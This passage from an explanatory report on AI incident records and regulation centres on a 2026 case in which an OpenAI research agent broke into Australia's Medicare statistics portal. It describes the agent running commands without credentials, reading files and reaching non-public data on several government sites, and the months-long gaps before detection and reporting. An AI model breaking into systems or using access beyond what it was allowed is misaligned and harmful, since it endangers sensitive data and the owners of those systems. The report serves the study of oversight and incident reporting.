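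The shop would do better to keep a short record of every decision and delete the bulky material sooner. The record could hold the score, the main grounds for the decision, the agent and policy versions, and any human review. The shop could keep it for as long as customers can reasonably complain, and delete payslips and full conversations after six months unless the customer has complained. An investigator could then no longer check some details, such as whether the agent misread a payslip, but could still check most of the policy.

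Testing for discrimination is also difficult because an auditor can't compare refusal rates by ethnic origin without knowing the applicants' ethnic origin. The July amendment lets deployers as well as providers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An outsider who wanted to repeat the test later might therefore have only the original results.

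### The Medicare portal in Australia

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it attacked the site after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

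| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email |
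| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The EU's 15-day limit would have shortened only the second period. It probably wouldn't have applied at all, because the Act generally excludes testing before a system goes on the market, and research on medical spending is not a listed high-risk use. (Testing in real-world conditions is an exception to the exclusion, and lawyers could argue about whether an agent loose on the live internet qualifies.)

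OpenAI's email said that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, and offered a briefing and "supporting evidence".

Services Australia had its own testers confirm the flaw and searched its logs to check that the agent had done nothing beyond what OpenAI described. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI for more context and helped arrange a call with its security team. Up to 19 September, Information Age's timeline records several discussions with OpenAI but no handover of the agent's traces.

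Like Hugging Face, the government needed OpenAI's traces to learn what else the agent had tried and why. Its early statements show how hard it was to judge the agent's activity without them. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister describing the agent's contact with three other Australian sites as "entirely normal". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that, by the time of a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

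Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the hearing. He said the company had waited because it wanted more of the facts, and had learned that it was better to notify people with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. If the portal's logs held evidence of the intrusion in June, nobody at the agency noticed it for nearly three months.

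KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet in ways they should not. Kwon said this monitoring had let OpenAI tell New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Because companies can only report incidents they have found, a reporting law would work best alongside a duty to look for them.

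Searching old records is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data on around 7,000 specialised processors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the review covers tests going back to November 2025. A company that deleted its logs after six months could have searched only as far back as April.
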